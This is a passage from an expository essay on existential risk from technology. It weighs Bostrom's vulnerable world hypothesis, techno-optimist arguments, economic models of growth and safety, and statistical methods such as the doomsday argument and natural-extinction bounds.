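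Joy himself reports some of the first replies. The computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may answer the fear that humans will slowly merge with machines, but nobody can get used to a plague that spreads in weeks. Others told him that none of this was new, which doesn't answer his concern if the old warnings were right. A chapter of *The Invisible Future* disagrees with Joy but does not dismiss him as a Luddite, an enemy of machines. It points out that Einstein and Oppenheimer, whom nobody could call Luddites, also gave early warnings about nuclear technology.

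Events since 2000 have given Joy's argument mixed support. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule and could copy themselves, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. His concern about biology has held up better, since biologists have made much of the work cheaper and easier. In *Our Final Hour*, Rees bet $1,000 that by 2020 a single act of bioterrorism or biological error would have killed a million people. Covid-19 killed many more than that, but scientists have not settled whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, so the pandemic can't yet count as evidence for either side.

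Knowledge alone is also rarely enough. Nielsen tells how Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, described a crude bomb that needed little more than explosives, hardware-store supplies, and about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide. The plutonium is the obstacle, and governments control it. Biological weapons require no single ingredient that is as hard to get, so governments have more trouble controlling them. But someone who knows how to make a pathogen must still manage to produce and release it without being caught.

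To commit mass destruction, a person needs both the ability and the motive. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that makes more than 8,000. But if only 30,000 people had the necessary skills, and they were as likely as anyone else to have the motive, a rate of one in a million would give an expected 0.03 people with both. The risk therefore depends heavily on how far the skills spread, and making a technique cheaper falls far short of putting it within everyone's reach.

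### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis extends Joy's concern to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck. They cannot put a ball back in the urn.

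More exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
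- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The argument for danger adds three premises to this: that the hypothesis is true, that invention will continue, and that the default condition will last. If all three hold, devastation is extremely likely. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and argues only that nobody should be confident it is false.

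"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In a world of eight billion, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. Civilisation might recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever caused an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also describes a stronger version limited to existential catastrophes, but most of his paper uses the lower threshold.

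He distinguishes four types of vulnerability by what makes the technology dangerous.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating capability | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first escapes retaliation |
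| Type-2b | Very many people have reasons to do something slightly harmful | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk of accidental disaster | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

In the "easy nukes" case, Bostrom asks what the physicist Leo Szilard could have done if his 1933 idea of a chain reaction had led to a bomb that any student could build. Few colleagues would have agreed to stop publishing without knowing why, and explaining why would have spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would have made people wonder what the government was hiding, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which by luck are very hard to make.

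A real accident supports the idea of hidden risk. Before the American "Castle Bravo" test of 1954, scientists calculated that their hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. They wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The actual force was 15 million tons, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Physicists had been right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but Castle Bravo shows that experts in the same field could overlook something important.

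### How many draws before disaster?

Small risks add up over many inventions just as they do over many centuries. Suppose every major invention has a 0.1% chance of being ruinous, regardless of how earlier inventions turned out. The chance that 500 inventions are all safe is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the risk of at least one ruinous invention is about 39%.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1% chance of ruin from each invention. With a chance of 0.01%, the risk from 500 inventions falls to about 5%, and with 1% it rises to more than 99%. Past inventions can't settle whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.01%, because even if people had already made 500 major inventions, survival would have been more likely than ruin at either rate. There is also no agreed way to count major inventions.

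A more basic objection is that the draws are not independent, because inventions also bring defences. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. Whether a technology is a black ball therefore depends on what else people have when it arrives. If the chance of ruin started at 0.1% per invention and defences halved it after every hundred inventions, the risk from all 500 would be about 18% instead of 39%.

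Bostrom accepts that the balls are connected, and imagines some tied together with string. But connections can also increase the risk, since one invention may make a more dangerous one possible. If the chance of ruin doubled after every hundred inventions instead of halving, the total risk would be about 96%. The objection therefore refutes the simple calculation but doesn't show that the true risk is lower. That risk depends on whether defences arrive in time. Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. This only makes sense if people can partly predict how dangerous a technology will be before they invent it.

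In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković thinks that researchers can often foresee which technologies will be dangerous. Engineers build new technologies out of existing ones, so researchers could map which inventions depend on which and mark the dangerous regions in advance. He says that a good mechanic doesn't need to know every part of a car to know where it is likely to fail. Such a map would be useful even if it were incomplete, and history suggests that it would be. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, one of the founders of nuclear physics, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading a report of the speech. An accurate map would also show people with bad intentions where to look.

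Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the default condition continues. He thinks many people who work on technology assume this without giving reasons, and he notes that neither view can be tested in the usual way. No number of safe inventions would prove the friendly view, and a ruinous one would refute it too late for anyone to benefit.

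### Changing the default condition

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because the default condition can change. Governments have become better at monitoring their citizens, and states might learn to cooperate once they saw a serious danger. Bostrom doubts that they would cooperate in time. The Cold War powers recognised the nuclear danger for decades without removing it, and a discovery in biology might leave only days or hours to respond.

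Bostrom considers several ways to prepare. Stopping technological development altogether would be unrealistic and, by his definition, an existential catastrophe in itself. Giving up particular lines of research is more promising. He suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. A disaster might require anything from one such person to many thousands, so halving their number would prevent it only in a narrow band of cases.

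Ćirković objects that this number isn't fixed. He argues that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise many of the people who would want to destroy civilisation, which he calls the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. His main illustration is fictional, so it shows how the effect could work but not how common it is. If he is right, though, intrusive policing could radicalise some of the people it was meant to catch.

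This matters because preventive policing is one of the two general remedies Bostrom considers. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers, who can send police or a drone. At about $140 per person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output. The other remedy is global governance strong enough to stop states from using devastating technologies or refusing to control them. Neither remedy could replace the other. Perfect policing at home would not stop a government from launching a first strike, and Bostrom admits that it might even make wars between states worse.

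Both remedies could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. A world government with total surveillance might fall under the control of a tyrant whom nobody could remove. Bostrom acknowledges that this could end political progress for good. His bar for devastation is low enough that people could recover from many of the disasters the remedies would prevent, but they might never recover from the tyranny. Suppose the chance of devastation is 39%, and one such disaster in twenty would be permanent. The existential risk is then about 2%. A remedy that prevented every disaster but carried a 3% chance of permanent tyranny would increase that risk.

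Bostrom replies that a system built calmly, with safeguards, might be less dangerous than one that frightened governments rushed to build in a crisis. For example, several independent bodies could share control of it, and officials could see only the information they needed. Nielsen is also interested in surveillance that protects liberty. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the American security agencies seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know about them. But those organisations face rival companies and states, while a global system might have no outside power to check it.

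Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that either remedy is desirable overall. He says the hypothesis gives one reason in their favour, to be weighed against other reasons. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. These would cover only some of the possible black balls, but they carry much less risk of tyranny and would be useful even if the urn contains no black ball.

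## Weighing the arguments that technology lowers the risk

Techno-optimists usually accept that some technologies are dangerous, but they think the benefits outweigh the harm. That is a claim about how good life will be on the whole. To conclude that existential catastrophe is unlikely, they also need to argue that technology makes humanity safer.

### What techno-optimists have to show

In *Techno-optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher argues that to defend their view, techno-optimists must say which things are good, establish the facts about them, show that the good outweighs the bad, and show that technology plays a large part in bringing this about. Someone who values long life, for example, can point to falling child mortality. Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist* adds that a fair evaluation must also count harms, such as damage to the environment and to mental health.

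Danaher considers five critiques:

- The values critique is that people disagree about what makes a life good, so the same facts may support optimism for one person and pessimism for another.
- The treadmill critique is that people get used to each improvement and soon take it for granted. Danaher replies that longer lives and less absolute poverty remain good however used to them people become.
- The sustainability critique is that growth uses up finite resources. Danaher replies that technology is becoming less wasteful. A drinks can took 85 grams of aluminium in the 1950s and 12.75 grams in 2011, though total use would still rise if people bought more than about seven times as many cans.
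- The irrationality critique is that confidence about the future goes beyond the evidence, since nobody knows what technology will be like in a hundred years.
- The insufficiency critique is that technology cannot ensure a good outcome by itself.

He concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism cannot be defended, but that a modest form may be. On this modest view, people can create institutions that develop and select the right technologies, and acting cautiously on this belief makes a good outcome more likely. This optimism is "agency-based" because it relies on what people can do and does not assume that technology will turn out well if they do nothing.

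A modest optimist could still give a high estimate of existential risk, if they doubt that people will build such institutions in time.

### Knowledge as protection

The physicist David Deutsch defends a much stronger optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In an interview for Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he defined optimism as "the proposition that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge", together with the claim that people can attain that knowledge. He reasons that people can bring about anything the laws of nature allow, if they know how, so any evil that those laws don't make unavoidable persists only because nobody has yet learned how to remove it. He expects new problems to keep appearing and doesn't predict that all will go well.

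Deutsch also argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. Forecasts of doom therefore leave out remedies that nobody has thought of yet. He uses this to argue against a general policy of avoiding whatever people don't know to be safe. People who follow that policy assume that carrying on with present knowledge is safe, although that may also lead to disasters nobody has foreseen. The policy would also block some of the discoveries needed to deal with those disasters. For example, a society that had forbidden microbiology for fear of biological weapons would have no antibiotics.

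This is a good argument against avoiding every uncertain step, but it does not count against particular precautions. Before anyone tested a nuclear bomb, physicists studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and that precaution itself produced knowledge. The fact that people can solve a problem also does not mean they will solve it in time. The scientists behind the Castle Bravo test learned of their mistake about lithium from the explosion itself, but nobody could use such a lesson after an existential catastrophe. If future knowledge is unpredictable, nobody can predict whether defences will arrive before the weapons they are meant to stop.

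### The danger of standing still

Deutsch's point about present knowledge leads to the more definite argument that if humanity stopped developing technology, it would still face asteroids and supervolcanoes, and it would keep the nuclear weapons and laboratory techniques it already has. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

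Natural risks contribute very little. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or about one in 8,700 per century. A halt that left people exposed only to natural risks would therefore be quite safe for a very long time.

The argument is much stronger for risks that people have already created. Suppose existing technology carries a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and a permanent halt to technological development would keep the risk at that level. Humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for ten thousand.

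Going back to an earlier state of technology would not help for long if people took the same path again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the next century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026) goes too far in using this reasoning against a technological pause, because a pause is temporary. At an annual risk of 0.1%, a ten-year pause would add a risk of about 1%, which would be worth taking if people used the time to reduce later risks by more than that. Even a permanent halt would make catastrophe certain only if the annual risk never fell towards zero. People can sometimes reduce a risk without inventing anything, for example by dismantling warheads, though they would have to keep it low for as long as humanity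 lasted.

### How growth could buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn this argument into a mathematical model. They first assume that the risk each year depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk rates over all future years. On a graph of risk against time, *X* is the area under the curve.

Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.1% a year. If this takes a hundred years, the chance of getting through is about 90%. At twice the speed it takes fifty years, and the chance is about 95%. Faster progress might bring the most dangerous years closer, and people living through them might think it had been a mistake, but the total risk would still be lower.

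The argument that acceleration lowers the risk works only if the risk eventually falls fast enough for the area under the curve of risk over time to be finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The argument also requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. In a case Trammell and Aschenbrenner give, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and acceleration can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.

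To explain why the risk might fall, the model includes a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The planner might ban a dangerous production process or pay for a system to detect pandemics. Consumption is *C* = *Ax*, where *A* is the maximum consumption that technology allows and *x* is the share that people keep. The annual risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β.

In their main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the risk also doubles. But if people keep their consumption at its old level and spend all the gains on safety, *x* halves and the risk falls to half its original level. In general, growth can lower risk in this way only if β is greater than α. In an early draft of the paper, Aschenbrenner also warned that under some conditions it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

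Whether people will choose to spend that much on safety depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. A rich society therefore loses little by giving up some consumption, and has more to lose if it is destroyed. The planner accepts rising risk in exchange for growth at first, but spending on safety eventually becomes worth more than spending on consumption, and the risk declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after similar curves that economists have drawn for pollution.

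If γ is greater than 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of lasting indefinitely. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on values above 1, which they think fit the economic evidence.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the result with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year, and a present risk of 0.1% a year. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is then about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap forward raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. Neither figure is a forecast, because they took the 0.1% from the Stern Review and chose other values partly to make the graph clear. They also admit that this simple version has an unattractive feature, which is that the planner spends nothing on safety until the risk peaks.

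### When the result fails

The argument depends mainly on societies using their wealth to become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who chooses the best policy by ordinary economic standards, though the planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future. They write that slowing technology would lower the total risk only if there were a "policy failure severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner.

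The argument is weakest on coordination, because the single planner in the model has no rivals. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that states spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, and that they might do so however rich they become. A government can value its citizens' lives very highly and still build a weapon because it expects its enemy to build one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also names a lack of coordination as something that could keep the risk from falling.

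Another objection was to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, in which the risk rose with total consumption. Thorstad objected, according to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of his work, that technology drives the risk and consumption does not. The 2024 version makes the risk depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets the objection.

The result is also less certain if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from living with them. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. In that comparison, 500 inventions carry the same total risk whether people make them in one century or in five, and people could reduce that risk only by stopping early.

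Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that safety policy can make speed useful even here. A system that monitors wastewater for new diseases can guard against ten risky experiments as easily as one, so running the experiments at the same time is cheaper. But that saving doesn't apply to protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. They conclude that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on this kind of risk.

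In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises the risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to this rate, but beyond it they have to choose between wealth and safety.

None of this is an argument against regulation. In the 2024 model, growth lowers the risk largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their paper does not support opposition to regulation, a view they think one might read into the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023).

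### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the same idea about the value of consumption but reaches a more cautious conclusion. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10% for every year people use it but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and he asks how long they should keep it running. He says he made up the risk figure to see what the answer depends on.

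A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Each further year of AI use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing everything, so continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, at a speed that depends on γ.

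| Value of γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use the system at all in any of these cases, because a year of life is already worth six times annual consumption and the threshold is then five times.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than extra wealth does. In a second model, with a single risk taken at the start, Jones finds that a society with γ at 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. If the technology also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. But Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would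 disagree, and anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk.

A high γ therefore supports growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and restraint in Jones's. It makes rich people willing to pay for safety, and for the same reason it makes them unwilling to risk their lives to become richer. Jones also assumes that people are safe from extinction if they decline to use the new technology, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that they are already in danger. Anyone who applies either model has to decide which assumption fits the technology.

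Growth and safety can also compete for the same researchers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a 2016 model by Jones in which growth uses people who could have worked on safety, but isn't otherwise harmful. If so, what researchers work on may matter more than how fast technology advances overall.

### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development, which Bostrom first proposed in 2002, avoids the choice between fast and slow progress. He thought it would often be impossible to stop a dangerous technology permanently, because someone would eventually develop it, but that people might still influence which inventions come first.

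The order in which technologies arrive can affect the total risk. Suppose a method for making dangerous viruses will arrive in twenty years, and a vaccine that defeats them in thirty. If the risk is 1% a year while people have no defence, the total risk over those ten years is about 10%. If all research went twice as fast, the method would arrive in ten years and the vaccine in fifteen, which would halve the dangerous period and reduce the risk to about 5%. If people sped up only the vaccine, so that it arrived at the same time as the method, there would be no dangerous period.

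Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that choosing between technologies in this way may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down research in general. The researcher Paul Christiano adds that growth must eventually reach physical limits, so reaching them sooner matters little to the far future, whereas the order of inventions may determine whether humanity survives.

It is hard to know which technologies are protective. Someone who designs a vaccine against a possible virus may have to learn how to make the virus. If Deutsch is right that nobody can predict future knowledge, nobody can plan the whole sequence of inventions. But the policy doesn't require a complete plan. For example, the scientists who called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria did not ask biologists to stop their other research.

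Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes a related position in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), which he calls "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. While "effective accelerationists" want technology in general to advance as fast as possible, Buterin favours inventions that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as better air filters, faster detection of disease outbreaks, and more secure software.

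The "d" also stands for decentralised. Buterin worries about concentrated power as well as catastrophe, so he prefers defences that don't need a powerful authority to run them. Such defences would avoid some of the danger in Bostrom's surveillance system. Clean air in every building would slow an engineered disease without anyone watching the people inside, and would also protect them from ordinary influenza.

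Defensive technology has limits. Filters cannot stop a nuclear explosion, and some defences can make an attack more likely. If a country could shoot down every missile, it would have less to fear from starting a war. Bostrom calls this a "safe first strike". Whether an invention counts as defensive therefore depends on who has it and what other weapons they have.

### A good record and a worse range of outcomes

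Many optimists, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, rely more on the record of progress than on models. Over the past two centuries, the share of children who die young has fallen from 43% to 4%, and literacy has risen from 12% to 85%. Technology clearly contributed to these gains.

In Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe*, Adam Salisbury accepts these figures but denies that they show humanity is heading in the right direction. He argues that they describe only what happened, not what could easily have happened instead. In the seventeenth century, no war could have threatened the whole species, because people fought with swords and simple guns. By the twentieth century, technology had made very good outcomes more likely but had also created what Salisbury calls a "grim left tail" of possible catastrophes.

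His main example is Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American ships were dropping explosives to force the submarine to the surface, and it had lost contact with Moscow. By Salisbury's account, the captain and the political officer wanted to fire a nuclear weapon, but on that submarine all three officers had to agree, and Arkhipov refused. If war had started that day, the record of progress would look very different.

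The objection succeeds, so a good record does not establish that the risk is low. Humanity's survival since 1945 is only weak evidence of safety. Longer, healthier lives add little to that evidence, because people could have enjoyed them even if humanity had barely escaped catastrophe.

But the objection doesn't show how likely the catastrophes are, or how many would be permanent. Salisbury thinks there is a "fair chance" humanity would not have recovered from a nuclear winter. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review, which found extinction unlikely even after a war that caused one, gives reason to doubt this. Arkhipov's refusal is good evidence that nuclear war came close, but much weaker evidence that humanity nearly ended.

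Technology can also prevent some natural disasters, for instance by finding asteroids early enough to deflect them. This can't lower existential risk much, because natural risk was already below about one in 8,700 per century. If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases add even 0.1 percent per century, technology has so far raised existential risk, even if it has removed every natural danger. The optimists' case therefore depends on whether new inventions and greater wealth will reduce the risks that earlier inventions created.

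## Estimating probabilities from records and models

General arguments can suggest whether technology raises or lowers existential risk, but they cannot show how large the risk is. Because humanity has never gone extinct, researchers must estimate the probability from records of smaller disasters, near misses, and humanity's survival so far, along with assumptions about how this evidence relates to extinction. Methods that use less evidence depend more on those assumptions.

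### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses almost no evidence. It estimates how long humanity will last from a person's position in the order of human births.

*Forecast for the Next Eon* explains the reasoning with two urns that look the same. One contains balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other balls numbered 1 to a million. Someone draws a ball from one of them and gets number 7. If the urns were equally likely at the start, the chance that this is the urn with ten balls is 0.99999, because a 7 is 100,000 times as likely to come from that urn as from the other.

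The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie argued that people should treat their own birth as a random draw of this kind. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) puts the birth rank of people alive today at about 50 billion, depending on who counts as human in prehistory. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that only 100 billion people will ever live, and a 99% chance that 100 trillion will. A rank of 50 billion is a thousand times as likely in the first case, so the probability of that case rises from 1% to 91%.

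The astrophysicist Richard Gott used time instead of births. If there is nothing special about the present, there is a 95% chance that it falls within the middle 95% of humanity's history. Gott took humanity to be 200,000 years old and concluded that it has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left.

Different versions of the doomsday argument give very different answers. Gott's reasoning implies a chance of about 0.05% that humanity will end in the next century, because a hundred years adds little to the 200,000 years humans have existed. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) puts the chance at about 20%. Counting births instead of years can make a difference of this size, because at the present rate about 13 billion people will be born in the next century, a large addition to the 50 billion born so far.

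Olum defends the most common reply in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. On this view, a person is more likely to exist if more people ever live, so each scenario's probability should first be multiplied by its number of people. In the example above, this favours the long future by a thousand to one and cancels the doomsday argument, so the chance of a short future returns to 1%. But Simpson points out that everyone who reasons this way will believe they live unusually early in history. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds the arguments for this reply flawed or inconclusive.

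*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) shifts the question from what people should believe to what they should choose. Someone who cares about average welfare would rather bet on an unrelated event than on humanity's survival, even if both are equally likely, because a prize raises the average more when fewer people ever live. Such a person would act as though doom were more likely than they believe it is.

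The doomsday argument can at most supply a prior, the probability someone starts with before looking at evidence about particular threats. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox note that priors matter unusually much in this field. In most sciences, new evidence soon outweighs a poor prior, but evidence about extinction is so sparse that the prior may largely determine the final estimate. Philosophers disagree about whether the doomsday argument works at all, so anyone who uses it should show how their estimate changes without it.

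### The natural rate

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated natural risk from the length of time that humans have survived. They looked for the annual chance of extinction, *m*, at which humans would have had only a 10% chance of surviving all *T* years:

(1 − *m*)^*T* = 0.1

The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about 2 million years old. Setting *T* at 2 million years makes *m* about 1 in 870,000 a year, or 1 in 8,700 a century. If the true rate were any higher, the genus would have had less than a one in ten chance of surviving this long. This does not mean there is a 90% probability that the true rate is lower, because nobody could calculate that probability without a prior.

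The bound changes with the record and with how much luck one is willing to allow.

| Record of survival | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (*Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

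This method has the great advantage of covering every natural danger, including those nobody has identified, which adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known dangers would miss.

The bound of 1 in 870,000 is the least secure of those that allow a 10% chance, because it treats the survival of a whole genus as the record of one species. *Homo* survived although some of its species, such as *Homo erectus*, died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found their bounds consistent with other evidence. But the highest estimate they cite for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is a risk of about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is well within the bounds from *Homo sapiens* alone but slightly above 1 in 870,000. Either way, the natural risk is far below 1% a century.

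In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), the risk researcher Seth Baum argues that the past may be a poor guide even to natural dangers, because early humans' survival is little evidence of how well modern civilisation would cope. A solar storm would have done almost no harm to people without electricity. A large one disrupted telegraphs in 1859, and a similar one today could damage power networks, satellites and pipelines. Small asteroids explode in the atmosphere every few years or decades, and between 1990 and 2018 seven prompted some kind of military reaction. In a tense period, a government might mistake one for a nuclear attack.

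The risk from disease is harder to estimate. A deadly infection in prehistory might have killed one isolated group and left no trace, while the same infection could now travel around the world by plane. Modern medicine reduces the danger, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

Baum's objection is strongest for the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and much younger in its present global form, so a record of 200,000 years cannot show that it is robust. The objection is weaker against the bound on extinction, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues already limit their result to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. They calculate that a natural disease could have more than a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year only if modern conditions had made that outcome at least 14 times as likely as before, and perhaps more than 870 times. Anyone who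 claims that the natural risk of extinction is high therefore has to explain how modern life has increased it so much.

Calculations from the historical record reveal very little about new technologies. Baum gives a rule of thumb that something that has not happened in *n* years has an annual chance of 1/(3*n*). For the 77 years from the first nuclear weapon to the date of his paper, this gives 0.4% a year, or about 35% a century. But the formula uses only the number of years, so it would give the same result for any harmless invention of 1945.

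### Catastrophes missing from the record

Even a long record can mislead, because it cannot include catastrophes that would have left nobody to observe them. This gap is called the anthropic shadow. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show that it can make people underestimate the danger.

Suppose there are 1,000 planets like the Earth, and half suffer a certain kind of catastrophe. Intelligent life later appears on 50 of those 500 planets and on all 500 of the others. Observers who pooled their records would find the catastrophe in the past of 50 of their 550 planets and estimate the risk at about 9%, when it was 50%.

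Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this could invalidate their bound by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. The effect was small in most of their models. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so unusually early, so their histories would be short. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low risk. When a single chance event makes a species capable of science, the bound changes by less than a factor of two, however rare that event is.

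This reasoning fails if science always takes about the same time to develop. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years, every observer would find a record at least that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The timing therefore seems to vary widely.

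Near misses can fill another gap in the record. Beard and colleagues describe work by the risk analyst Gordon Woo, who points out that rare events are often absent from short records. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance of no hits in a hundred years. Someone who counted only hits would probably conclude there was no risk.

Counting close passes would give a better answer. A circle centered on the Earth and ten times as wide covers a hundred times the area, so if we ignore gravity, about one in a hundred asteroids that pass through it should hit the Earth. If astronomers saw 40 pass through it in a century, they could estimate 0.4 hits a century, or about a 0.4% chance of a hit each year.

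Researchers can calculate the ratio of misses to hits for asteroids from geometry, but they have no similar method for nuclear war. Historians can count the false alarms and crises since 1945, but nobody knows how many such events it takes, on average, to produce one war. Anyone who uses the count to estimate a probability has to choose that ratio by judgement.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

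When small disasters are common and large ones rare, researchers can find a pattern in the small ones and extend it to the large ones. They often assume a power law, in which each doubling in size reduces the number of events by the same factor. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed this about deaths from biological attacks, and other researchers have assumed it about solar storms.

Suppose attacks that kill at least 100 people happen once every ten years, and that attacks a hundred times deadlier are ten times rarer. An attack that kills at least 10,000 would then happen about once a century, and one that kills at least a million about once in a thousand years. If the same pattern held up to all 8 billion people, an attack that killed everyone would happen about once in 89,000 years, a risk of about 0.1% a century. But if attacks a hundred times deadlier are a hundred times rarer, such an attack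 would happen about once in 800 million years.

The two results differ by a factor of about 9,000, and a record of only small attacks may not be enough to choose between the slopes. It also can't show that the line continues for much larger attacks. Killing the last people on Earth may require means that no ordinary attacker has, in which case the true frequency falls much faster as attacks approach that scale. Alternatively, a new technology could make enormous attacks possible without changing the number of small ones.

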